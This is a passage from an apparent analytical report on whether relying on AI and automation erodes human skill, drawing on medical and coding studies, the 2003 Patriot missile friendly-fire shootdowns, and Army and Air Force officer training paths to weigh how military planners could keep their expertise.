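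The patients may also have differed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for everything. In the second period the detection rate with the tool on was 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the tool could not make up for it, or there was less to find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against blaming AI alone.

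Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors had not forgotten how to recognize a growth, and their performance might recover quickly.

A newer trial is consistent with that. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with an AI tool. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent with the tool and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first period and the last.

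The trial could still have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a true rate of about 23 to 31 percent after using the tool. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden a decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors, those doctors were still using the tool on other days, and suggest that the loss may fade once the tool is gone.

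The Norwegian result is less reassuring for the military, because it could hide a temporary loss of skill. The experienced doctors did about 174 examinations each after the tool was removed, and the published rate is an average over all of them, so a doctor who was rusty for the first 20 would hardly affect it. A commander whose planning software fails during a war would not have a long run of routine operations in which to recover.

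*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. One study is not enough to show that experts generally lose skill within months.

### Newcomers who learn with the machine

The evidence that people fail to acquire skills when a machine does the work is stronger in one respect, because researchers have randomly assigned people to learn with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

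Those who had used the assistant scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper itself reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, although everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

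The largest gap was in debugging, which means finding out why a program does not work. The programmers without AI made more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this taught them to debug. Debugging is also the part of the quiz most like reviewing a machine's plan, because both require finding the fault in a product that looks finished.

Averages hide how differently people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by what they did:

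| How people used the assistant | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and repair their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
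| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. This is weak evidence that officers can learn just as much with a machine if they ask it good questions, because the groups are tiny and people chose how to work. Those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

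The quiz came straight after about half an hour of work, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted or whether the AI users would have caught up after doing more tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which need less input from the user than a chat assistant. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

Another endoscopy study had a result in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with an AI tool and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 examinations alone, without AI, the AI-trained group found precancerous growths in 35.5 percent of patients and the other group in 30.3 percent. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, each group had only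 three doctors and they were not assigned at random, so one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference.

But a tool could plausibly teach in one setting and prevent learning in another. The endoscopy software marks a spot, and the trainee has to look at it and decide what it is. Trainees also still handle the instrument and do at least 500 supervised examinations. The coding assistant, by contrast, could hand over a finished answer.

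Human command and machine control is closer to the coding assistant, while software that pointed out weaknesses in an officer's own plan would be more like the endoscopy tool.

### People who could check but do not

Participants in the American defense debate often discuss loss of skill alongside research on chatbot users who accept answers without checking them. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes a 2026 Wharton School study in which Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender." According to the article, people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong.

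It is harder to show that people knew the answers were wrong than to show that they accepted them, because this requires evidence about what they believed at the time. The article gives no sample size or error rate, so it only weakly supports any estimate of how often officers would do the same.

A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's usual way of talking to people made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. That could be a problem for commanders, who may use their confidence to decide when a plan needs another look. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write an Air Force Research Laboratory paper on the subject, worries that language models also discourage experienced analysts from using their intuition, which they may need most in unusual cases.

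None of this is in itself a loss of skill. The Army War College team that built on a flawed AI plan may have been able to find the flaw. An experimenter could test this by giving officers some flawed plans with the machine's recommendation attached and some without. Officers who find eight flaws in ten when they work alone, but four when the machine has endorsed the plan, still have the skill and are not using it. A warning or a better screen might help them, but it would not help officers who find four either way.

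The two problems may well make each other worse, though. An officer who stops checking the machine's work also stops practicing, and after a few years might no longer be able to check it.

### How much of this applies to a planning staff

All of these people worked outside military headquarters. The Patriot missile crews of 2003 were military, but they were firing at aircraft and missiles, not planning operations. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users. A former senior official told the publication that the pace of deployment might be the reason.

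The tasks in the civilian studies resemble different parts of force tasking. Spotting a growth on a screen is like spotting a launcher in a drone video, so the endoscopy results apply more to targeting analysts than to planners. The pilots had to remember where they were in a sequence and work out why their instruments disagreed, which is close to what a battle manager does when a plan starts to go wrong. Programming is the most similar to drafting a course of action, because both require fitting parts together under constraints.

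Planning skill is probably harder to gain and to recover than the skills in these studies, because planners get slower, less clear feedback and fewer attempts. A programmer can see a program fail within seconds, and a pilot who misses a turn can find out within minutes. A planner may wait days for an exercise to test the plan, and even then may not learn whether the plan or its execution was at fault. Staffs plan often in exercises but rarely in war, so if software took over planning in exercises too, it would remove most of the practice.

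Planning in a team could make the loss smaller or larger. If one officer has forgotten how long a river crossing takes, another may remember, but this protection disappears if everyone has relied on the same software. Military staffs also change quickly, so a staff could lose most of its skill without any individual getting worse. Suppose all the planners in a headquarters have experience of planning by hand. If the headquarters replaces a random third of its planners each year with people who have learned only with the machine, about 30 percent of the staff would have that experience after three years and about 9 percent after six.

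A useful study would therefore have to test whole staffs as well as individuals. Before any staff received the software, each would write a plan unaided and then review ten seriously flawed plans mixed with sound ones, so that rejecting everything would not earn a good score. The researchers would then randomly assign some staffs to use the software for a year of exercises and others to continue by hand. Afterwards, all the staffs would repeat the test with new problems, and judges would grade the results without knowing which staff had produced them.

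A second test after a month of planning by hand would show whether any loss of skill was temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect. The study would also need newcomers in both groups, because testing only experienced planners would not show what happens to people who never get that experience. The researchers would have to disconnect the software during the tests. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot, even after a clearer warning.

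The main difficulty would be finding enough staffs to test. Suppose staffs that plan by hand find 60 percent of the flaws. By a standard calculation that allows for some similarity among each staff's answers, the study would need about 18 staffs in each group to reliably detect a fall to 40 percent, and about 73 to detect a fall to 50 percent. The services could probably manage the smaller study, but it could easily miss a fall to 50 percent, which would mean overlooking one more flaw in every ten.

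## Patriot missile crews in 2003: a military case

The closest military evidence comes from two accidents during the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, when US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The crews had to supervise a machine's decisions with little training in how it could go wrong. They also had faulty equipment and poor communications, so their lack of expertise explains only part of what happened.

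### What the machine did and what it left to the crew

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies each object on the radar, partly by how it flies and whether it answers an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). A small crew in a van watches the results on a screen, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

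In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on air defense systems for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

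The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, they needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle every step. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on the automatic mode, but could not persuade the Army's system and training developers. The Army then reduced operator training and the experience level of its crews.

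An American Patriot officer could qualify to control a battery's fire after about eight months, according to *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006). Enlisted operators took about nine months, and maintenance filled more than half of their 19-week course. Israeli Patriot officers needed at least 31 months, including time in units, and American air traffic controllers in comparable jobs needed 28 to 40. American crews therefore had much less preparation, but the comparison includes no error rates, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the longer training prevents.

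### The shootdowns of March and April 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them on their screen. The system sent the object an identification request and got no reply. The crew fired and shot down the Tornado, killing the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

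The crew had little time to decide, and waiting could have got them killed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the time as about one minute, while Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives it as less than ten seconds. The Ministry's figure is probably better, because it comes from an inquiry into this one accident that had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

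The crew could do little to check what the screen showed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault the airmen did not know about, probably in its power supply. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed.

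Before the second shootdown, another Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The public accounts mention no deaths in that incident.

After the loss of the Tornado, batteries put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted to check again before anything fired. But the software stayed in automatic mode, so it could engage a target as soon as a launcher returned to ready.

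On April 2, a false ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators later blamed on electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker, searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, found a Navy F/A-18. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported that the pilot, 30-year-old Lieutenant Nathan White, was on a bombing run near Karbala.

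Hawley's 2007 report instead describes the software mistaking the aircraft itself for a missile. If the later account is right and the track on the screen was interference, skill at telling aircraft from missiles would not have helped. The crew would have had to recognize the interference. Hawley gives no decision time for this case.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. US Central Command eventually decided against any disciplinary action (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). It had also found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was not negligent and had followed the rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

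### Separating the causes

The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon's outside advisers on science and technology, identified three shortfalls. The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone." Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not this war.

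That method fitted so badly because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. In an attack by 400 missiles, the same four false alarms would be about 1 percent of the total. Equally accurate software could therefore deserve much less trust in the first war than in the second.

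The table sorts the causes of each shootdown, using the British inquiry for the Tornado and Hawley's 2017 account for the F/A-18.

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification equipment | The aircraft's IFF failed, and the battery lacked the backup codes | No clear role, since the track was false |
| Classification | The criteria covered missiles from around the world and fitted a descending aircraft | Interference produced a false missile track |
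| Links to other units | The battery had no direct link to its headquarters | Headquarters gave an order without allowing for the batteries' settings |
| Doctrine | Crews were to engage early and trust the system | Standby launchers served as a safety catch while automatic mode stayed on |
| Crew expertise | Training neglected false alarms and the particular threat from Iraq | The director did not foresee what the order would do |

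Some of these causes go back to people outside the crews. Ding (2024) examines four military accidents involving software and argues that choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to each, though human error played a part. Hawley also begins his explanation with design, arguing that the developers automated what they could and left operators to "take care of" the rest, without establishing what those tasks were or whether people could do them.

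### Drills instead of judgment

Hawley studied the crews at the request of Major General Michael Vane, then the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defense. Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Hawley found that the Army trained crews to fight an air battle much as it trained them to set up their equipment. Drilling works well for setting up a launcher because the steps are fixed. But in an air battle, the crew has to judge the situation before it knows which step comes next. Hawley and colleagues point out that a trainee could pass every task and still not understand the battle as a whole.

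Practice in the units did little to make up for this. Trainees often worked through simulated battles without an expert to explain why a decision was good or bad. After about three runs of the same scenario, they recognized it and began to game it. Crews also came to believe they were ready for combat because they were good at the drills, and the Army's evaluations reinforced this belief by testing the same drills. The Army board that investigated the shootdowns called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard."

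Operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the Army did not include this in training. Leaving it out may have mattered as much as the short courses. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that people can manage imperfect automation if somebody warns them where it fails. Giving crews that warning would have taken far less time than turning novices into experts.

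Hawley has a professional stake in explanations based on training and design, but he warned about the automatic mode 11 years before the war. That warning is better evidence than an explanation devised afterwards. He adds that his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make but not when or how often.

### How much the lack of expertise explains

The Tornado was lost only because several things went wrong together, and fixing any one of them might have saved it, so nobody can measure how much of the blame belongs to the crew's lack of expertise. The Ministry of Defence was confident that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement, but it did not claim the same for a better-trained crew.

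A more expert crew might have doubted that Iraq was firing an anti-radiation missile from that direction, or waited to see whether the object changed course. But the crew had instructions to engage early, and an expert crew that followed them could have fired too. Researchers could have tested this by putting experienced and newly qualified crews through a simulation of the same minute, but no public account describes such a test.

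A lack of expertise probably explains more of the F/A-18 shootdown. A tactical director who remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode would have known that the order was in effect an order to fire. But this is knowledge of how the machine works, which a service can write down and teach, rather than tacit tactical knowledge.

The Army had lowered the experience level of its crews, and most of the soldiers in the vans had probably never learned to fight an air battle by their own judgment. They resembled newcomers who have always had a machine do the work, so it would also be misleading to say that they had lost a skill.

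### What became of the reforms

The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it. The full report is classified, but in a passage Hawley could quote, the board also asked for confusing training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises."

The first large trial of the changes, in 2006, went badly. The Army had revised the software and given the battalion a new command post so that two people in a van would no longer make the decision to fire. Hawley observed the training beforehand and found that the test unit completed the scheduled events but did not reach the required performance. During the test, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent." Tracks and network links also kept dropping out, so the test does not show how much the crews contributed to the failures.

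The request to release the software mostly omitted these problems. According to Hawley, one reason training was so hard to fix was that evaluators could inform the responsible commands when a test exposed bad training, but could not make them act. For faulty equipment, the Army required the developers to submit a plan for correcting it.

By 2017, the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and had added checks before a launch. Trainees practiced incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the software's classifications. But Hawley found that courses were not much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. The same kinds of errors occurred again in tests when events did not follow the script. In a later study of how to train Patriot crews, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues still describe supervisory control as "largely unaddressed" in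 air and missile defense.

Terrill (2026), in *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS*, reports that the Army later planned to merge several air and missile defense roles into one specialty from October 1, 2026, starting with about 300 soldiers. The merger could keep soldiers in air defense work for longer, or it could give each of them more systems to learn in the same time. Its effect will depend largely on how long the training and postings last.

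### How far the comparison with force tasking goes

A person's approval can become a formality, as it did with Patriot. Hawley writes that decision makers considered the requirement for human control met if a "warm body" was at the console. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Human command and machine control would rely on the same kind of approval. A service might also cut training after good early results, as the Army did after 1991.

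The order that led to the destruction of the F/A-18 used a few ordinary words, which had a lethal effect because the speaker had overlooked a software setting. A commander using a machine control system could make much the same mistake by moving one task up the list and unintentionally stripping another of its units. The danger would grow if the system issued its own orders, as Clark and colleagues expect it eventually to do.

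Patriot crews differ from planning staffs most in how much time they have. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so the case applies better to battle managers than to staffs planning days ahead. It also applies better to software that carries out plans than to software that only drafts them.

The Patriot crews were also judging one object and one weapon. A plan for a whole force contains many judgments, and a false assumption in the software could affect dozens of units at once. The plan's failure might be harder to notice because people may blame bad luck when a mediocre plan achieves half its aims, whereas the loss of an aircraft sets off an inquiry.

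Returning decisions to people also has drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's use in war, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this effectively removed them from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can. He still supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, provided crews know when to doubt it.

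The accidents are therefore good evidence that people with little training supervise a machine poorly, but much weaker evidence that supervisors must once have done the machine's job themselves, because what the crews lacked in 2003 was mostly knowledge of Patriot's own faults and settings. They could have learned much of this without ever planning an air battle by hand.

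## How commanders would be trained if junior officers plan less

Patriot crews could have learned about their software's faults in a classroom, but tactical knowledge takes much longer to acquire, and officers in the American services learn it over a career. An Army officer usually serves about 17 years before commanding a battalion of several hundred soldiers. If software did most of the planning in those years, the services would have to choose which parts of officers' planning practice to keep and how to replace the rest.

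### The path to battalion command

The table shows a typical infantry career. Most of the timings come from the 2019 edition of *DA Pam 600-3*, the U.S. Army's guide to officer careers. A 2023 edition has since replaced it, so the years are approximate.

| Years of service | Rank | School | Main posts | Chances to plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Lieutenant | First infantry course | Platoon leader, company second-in-command | Many small plans, often tested the same day |
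| 4 to 10 | Captain | Captains' course | Company commander, battalion or brigade staff | Company plans, and parts of larger ones |
| 10 to 17 | Major | Staff college | Battalion or brigade operations officer or second-in-command | A few large plans, tested mainly in exercises |
| 17 to 20 | Lieutenant colonel | War college, for some | Battalion commander, for those selected | Mostly guiding and approving the staff's plans |

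The first infantry course lasts 95 days (Quattrone 2025, *Transformation Before Contact*). According to a U.S. Army briefing for future infantry officers, they get 9 to 18 months as rifle platoon leaders. Officers typically spend seven years as majors, which *Field Grade Years* (Coffman 2018) calls the journeyman years before battalion command.

In a planning repetition, an officer makes a plan, sees it tested and gets feedback. Lieutenants get many repetitions. A platoon leader can plan an ambush in the morning, run it against another platoon in the afternoon, and hear from the company commander that evening why it failed. Majors get fewer, because a battalion or brigade needs a large exercise to test a plan properly. The brigade at Fort Polk, for example, produced only three orders during its exercise.

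The Army already gives up some of this practice to broaden officers' experience. Its 2019 guide calls for limiting officers' time in the most important posts of their branch so that they can also teach, study or work with other agencies. According to the guide, almost 70 percent of posts for lieutenant colonels and colonels are in schools, offices and other supporting organizations, so even without automation, many senior officers do little tactical planning.

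The Army selects battalion commanders through a central board and a Command Assessment Program. The program mainly tests fitness, writing, reasoning and leadership, so a candidate can do well without showing that they can write a sound tactical plan or find the flaw in a bad one.

Air Force battle managers start with a course at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. In 2019, the service cut the course from 175 training days to 135 and asked students to learn more on their own, according to *Optimized ABM syllabus saving time, empowering students* (Ley, 2019). About 160 officers graduate each year (Duell, 2023). Graduates then learn from instructors in their units. A few experienced captains attend the Air Force Weapons School, where a course of about six months trains the service's expert tactical instructors.

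Battle managers get practice making decisions much faster than infantry planners, because they may learn within minutes whether they sent the right aircraft. But their early practice covers a narrow part of the job. Captain Travis Henry, the course's first Marine instructor, describes the training as "very focused on the Air Force fight and Air Force jets" (Beavers, 2026, *337th Air Control Squadron welcomes first Marine Corps instructor*). This helps explain why crews in the DASH experiments struggled with other services' weapons.

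Officers who go on to plan whole air campaigns usually also attend a staff college. From the 2025-26 academic year, the Air Force is sending 60 percent of the top third of officers selected for schooling at that level to its own Air Command and Staff College in residence, according to Air University's *Air Force announces IDE/SDE in-residence attendance change*. In December 2025 it gave officers one more year in which to attend, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force announces changes to officer developmental education* (2025). Residential schools would be a natural place to keep teaching officers to plan by hand, though neither change concerns automation.

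### Whether officers learn tactics mainly by planning

The case for preserving junior officers' planning depends on the assumption that officers gain tactical knowledge mainly by making plans and seeing them tested. The river crossing described earlier partly contradicts this. The officer who expected the bank to turn to mud had learned that by towing trucks, and could have learned it while carrying out somebody else's plan. Officers could still gain that kind of experience under automated planning as long as people drove the trucks, but mosaic warfare would replace many of the trucks with uncrewed vehicles.

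Planning requires officers to predict what will happen. If an officer estimates that a column will cross in 12 minutes and it takes 36, the officer has to explain the difference. Someone who only followed the order may remember that the crossing was slow but never ask what the plan had assumed.

Research suggests that the quality of each repetition matters as well as the number. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer describe deliberate practice as work designed to improve a particular part of a performance, with feedback and a chance to try again. The best violinists they studied had practiced for an average of about 7,400 hours by age 18, compared with about 5,300 for good ones. Much of a staff officer's planning is not deliberate practice, because the feedback comes late and the officer rarely gets to repeat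 the problem.

The amount of practice also predicts performance better in some fields than in others. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald pooled 88 studies in 2014 and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26 percent of the variation in performance in games but less than 1 percent in professions. The figure for professions may be so low partly because practice and performance are hard to measure there. Even so, the finding is a reason not to judge officers' skill by how many times they have practiced planning.

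Officers can get useful practice without writing a full plan. In a tactical decision game, a player reads a short scenario, has a few minutes to decide what to do and issue orders, and then defends the decision to a group. In the early 2000s, the Army Research Institute tried a related method, *Think Like a Commander*, with captains. The captains listed what a commander should consider in a scenario, such as the enemy's likely response, and compared their lists with points that experts had identified. They found more of the experts' points as they worked through the scenarios, even though the instructors gave them less time. This shows that they improved at the exercise, but it is weaker evidence that they would plan better in the field.

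Officers can also learn from critique. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found in a 2013 analysis of 46 samples that structured debriefs improved performance by about 25 percent on average. The Army's 2023 guide lists observer-controller duty at the National Training Center among the posts that broaden officers. Observer-controllers follow visiting units through an exercise and lead the discussion afterward, so they may see dozens of other officers' plans succeed or fail.

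Reviewing a machine's plans might offer similar lessons, but probably not to beginners. In *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples* (2007), Große and Renkl gave students correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. Students who knew the subject fairly well learned from the mixture, while those who knew little did better with correct solutions alone. If the same is true of tactics, a new lieutenant will learn less than a major from looking for faults in machine plans.

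Planning is less essential to learning tactics than is usually assumed, because officers also learn by carrying out plans, playing short games and discussing other people's mistakes. But planning makes them commit to a prediction, and they probably need some early practice at it before critique can teach them much.

### A shortfall that takes 17 years to arrive

No public count exists of how many times an officer practices planning, so these figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an infantry officer now gets 120 planning repetitions before battalion command. Suppose also that software starts making half the plans for platoons and 80 percent of those for larger units, while the schools still teach planning by hand.

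| Stage | Repetitions now | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| First infantry course | 10 | 10 |
| Platoon leader and other lieutenant posts | 30 | 15 |
| Captains' course | 15 | 15 |
| Company command and staff posts as a captain | 35 | 7 |
| Staff college | 10 | 10 |
| Operations officer and other posts as a major | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 120 | 61 |

The officer would lose about half the practice. Schools would provide 35 of the remaining 61 repetitions, so what they teach would matter much more than it does now. If the schools also let software make 80 percent of the plans, the total would fall to 33.

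The loss of planning experience would affect battalion commanders slowly. If every unit gets the software in 2028 and officers still take command in their 18th to 20th years of service, the first commanders to have worked with it for their whole careers would take command in the mid-to-late 2040s.

| Officer's position in 2028 | Battalion command | Repetitions by then |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving staff college after 12 years' service | 2033 to 2036 | 104 |
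| Leaving the captains' course after 5 years' service | 2040 to 2043 | 76 |
| Newly commissioned | 2045 to 2048 | 61 |

If the Army looked only at its battalion commanders in 2035, it could easily miss that they had 13 percent less practice than their predecessors. The full shortfall among battalion commanders would appear 17 years after the software arrived, and later among colonels and generals. If the Army then restored planning by hand for new lieutenants in 2046, the first of them would not command battalions until about 2063. Retraining officers already in service would be faster, but it would have to make up for many years of missed practice at once.

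The software will also have changed a great deal by then. It may have become so reliable that commanders no longer need to catch its tactical errors, in which case losing the practice would matter little. But the Army has to decide how to train its lieutenants long before it can know this. Keeping some practice would protect the Army if commanders still need to catch those errors, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the resources it takes.

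### Junior leaders on their own

Under the CSBA study's proposals for mosaic warfare, some junior officers would be responsible for more tactical decisions, while software would take over much of the planning that prepares them to make those decisions. Clark and colleagues want the machine control system to let "very junior leaders with minimal staff" manage the forces they can still reach when an enemy cuts their links to senior commanders.

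These forces would also be more varied than those a junior officer commands today. Clark and colleagues would replace separate air, land and sea commands with commanders who each control a mixture of forces, so a captain trained in the infantry might direct drones, jammers and uncrewed boats.

Clark and colleagues envisage copies of the control system throughout the force, so a leader who lost communications could still get a plan from the nearest copy. The danger is that nobody else would review it. A captain's plan normally goes to a more experienced officer, who might notice that two columns cannot share a ford. An isolated captain would have to spot such a problem alone, and might not have learned to, because the software would have done most of the planning for years.

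Automation could help junior leaders in their first years even if it later made them weaker senior commanders. A lieutenant with two years' service has little planning experience today, and would probably do better with a competent planning system than without one. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report for the policy research organization RAND, Burdette (2026) also recommends using AI in concepts that rely on mission command, the practice of letting subordinates decide how to achieve a commander's aims. But if the services give subordinates more freedom, they have more reason to train them well.

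Clark and colleagues discuss training only briefly and leave the details and costs to further study. They think commanders will need to understand how the control system works. They suggest that training might focus on creativity in crafting task orders, or on adapting under stress and in new situations, whereas they say much of today's training stresses uniformity and process.

Writing good task orders takes skill. A commander who tells the system to destroy the launchers threatening a convoy will get plans for destroying launchers. If the order is to stop the launchers from firing on the convoy between 4:00 and 7:00 a.m., the system can also consider jamming the radar, sending decoys or delaying the convoy. These options might put fewer people at risk.

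Choosing between the orders also requires tactical knowledge. The commander has to know that jamming could work for three hours, and that launchers left intact might attack the next convoy. Officers who practiced only writing orders might learn which wording produced a high score without learning why the plan worked. The training would be more useful if they also had to predict how the machine would carry out each order and what could make the plan fail.

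### Planning first, then comparing

The simplest way to preserve practice is to have officers make their own plan before they see the system's. An officer would sketch a course of action, have the system generate one, and explain the differences. If the system's plan used a route that the officer had rejected, one of the two plans probably drew on information that the other lacked.

Research on teaching gives fairly good support for planning first. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 53 studies and found that students generally learned more when they attempted a problem before being taught how to solve it. The average advantage was 0.36 standard deviations, which would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. The students were mostly learning mathematics and science, so the gain for officers could be smaller. The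 airline pilots' comments described earlier also support planning first.

If a staff produced three plans a day in a ten-day exercise and spent 20 minutes sketching each one first, the sketches would take ten hours in total. There is time for this in an exercise, and often in a headquarters that plans days ahead. A battle manager with two minutes to redirect an aircraft would have to practice sketching in a simulator or after the shift.

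Software could also make the sketches more instructive than ordinary planning. A force can normally carry out only one plan, so officers rarely learn what would have happened under the plans the commander rejected. A simulator could run both the officer's plan and the machine's and show where each failed. An instructor would still have to explain what the simulator omitted, such as the effects of mud.

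Schools could easily have students sketch a plan before seeing the machine's, since they already ask students to write plans. Units would find this harder because a commander in a hurry may skip the sketch, and an officer who expects the machine's answer in ten seconds may not try very hard. Instructors could encourage effort by grading the first attempt before they release the machine's plan.

### Exercises with the system switched off

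Training with the software switched off lets officers practice planning from start to finish and prepares them to work when an enemy disrupts the network. It also exposes weaknesses that would go unnoticed with the software on. In Volz's experiment, alternating between manual and automated tools limited the loss of skill, which modestly supports this approach.

The main drawback of practicing without the software is the exercise time it takes. A brigade visits a major training center too rarely to spend the whole exercise working in a way it hopes never to use in war. Battalions could hold most of their unaided planning sessions at their own bases, and the training center exercise could include one unannounced network failure. Commanders would need to know beforehand that evaluators would not mark them down for being slower without the software, or many would find reasons to keep it on.

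The best time for battle managers to work without software is probably at the start of their training. The Tyndall course could teach students to match aircraft and targets by hand before they use a tool that does it. Ten extra days for 160 officers a year would add about 1,600 student days, a quarter of the number the 2019 cut would save at that enrollment. The longer course would also require more instructors, and the Air Force needs the same experienced people to test its software.

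During these exercises, the services could let software handle the formatting and calculations and withhold only its proposed plan. Officers would then have more time for the decisions the services want them to learn to make.

### AI opponents and simulators

AI could also give officers far more practice than they get now. An officer could fight the same battle 20 times against a simulated enemy that changed its tactics, and receive a critique after each attempt. In the illustrative example, each officer lost 59 planning repetitions to automation. At two hours per simulated battle, the officer could make these up in 118 hours, or about 15 working days spread over 17 years. Even if the officer learned only half as much from each simulated battle as from a repetition in the field, it would take about 30 working days.

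The most encouraging evidence comes from the board game Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved markedly after programs began to beat the best humans, and they made more moves that nobody had tried before. So people can learn from a machine that is better than they are. But Go players still compete without the program's help, and they can trust its judgment because the rules never change.

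War has no fixed rules, so a training simulator may reward tactics that would fail against a real enemy. Patriot trainees began to game a scenario after about three runs, and an officer who fought 59 battles in one simulator would have many more chances to learn its quirks. Designers can vary the terrain, the enemy and the equipment failures, but they need experienced officers to judge whether the variations are realistic.

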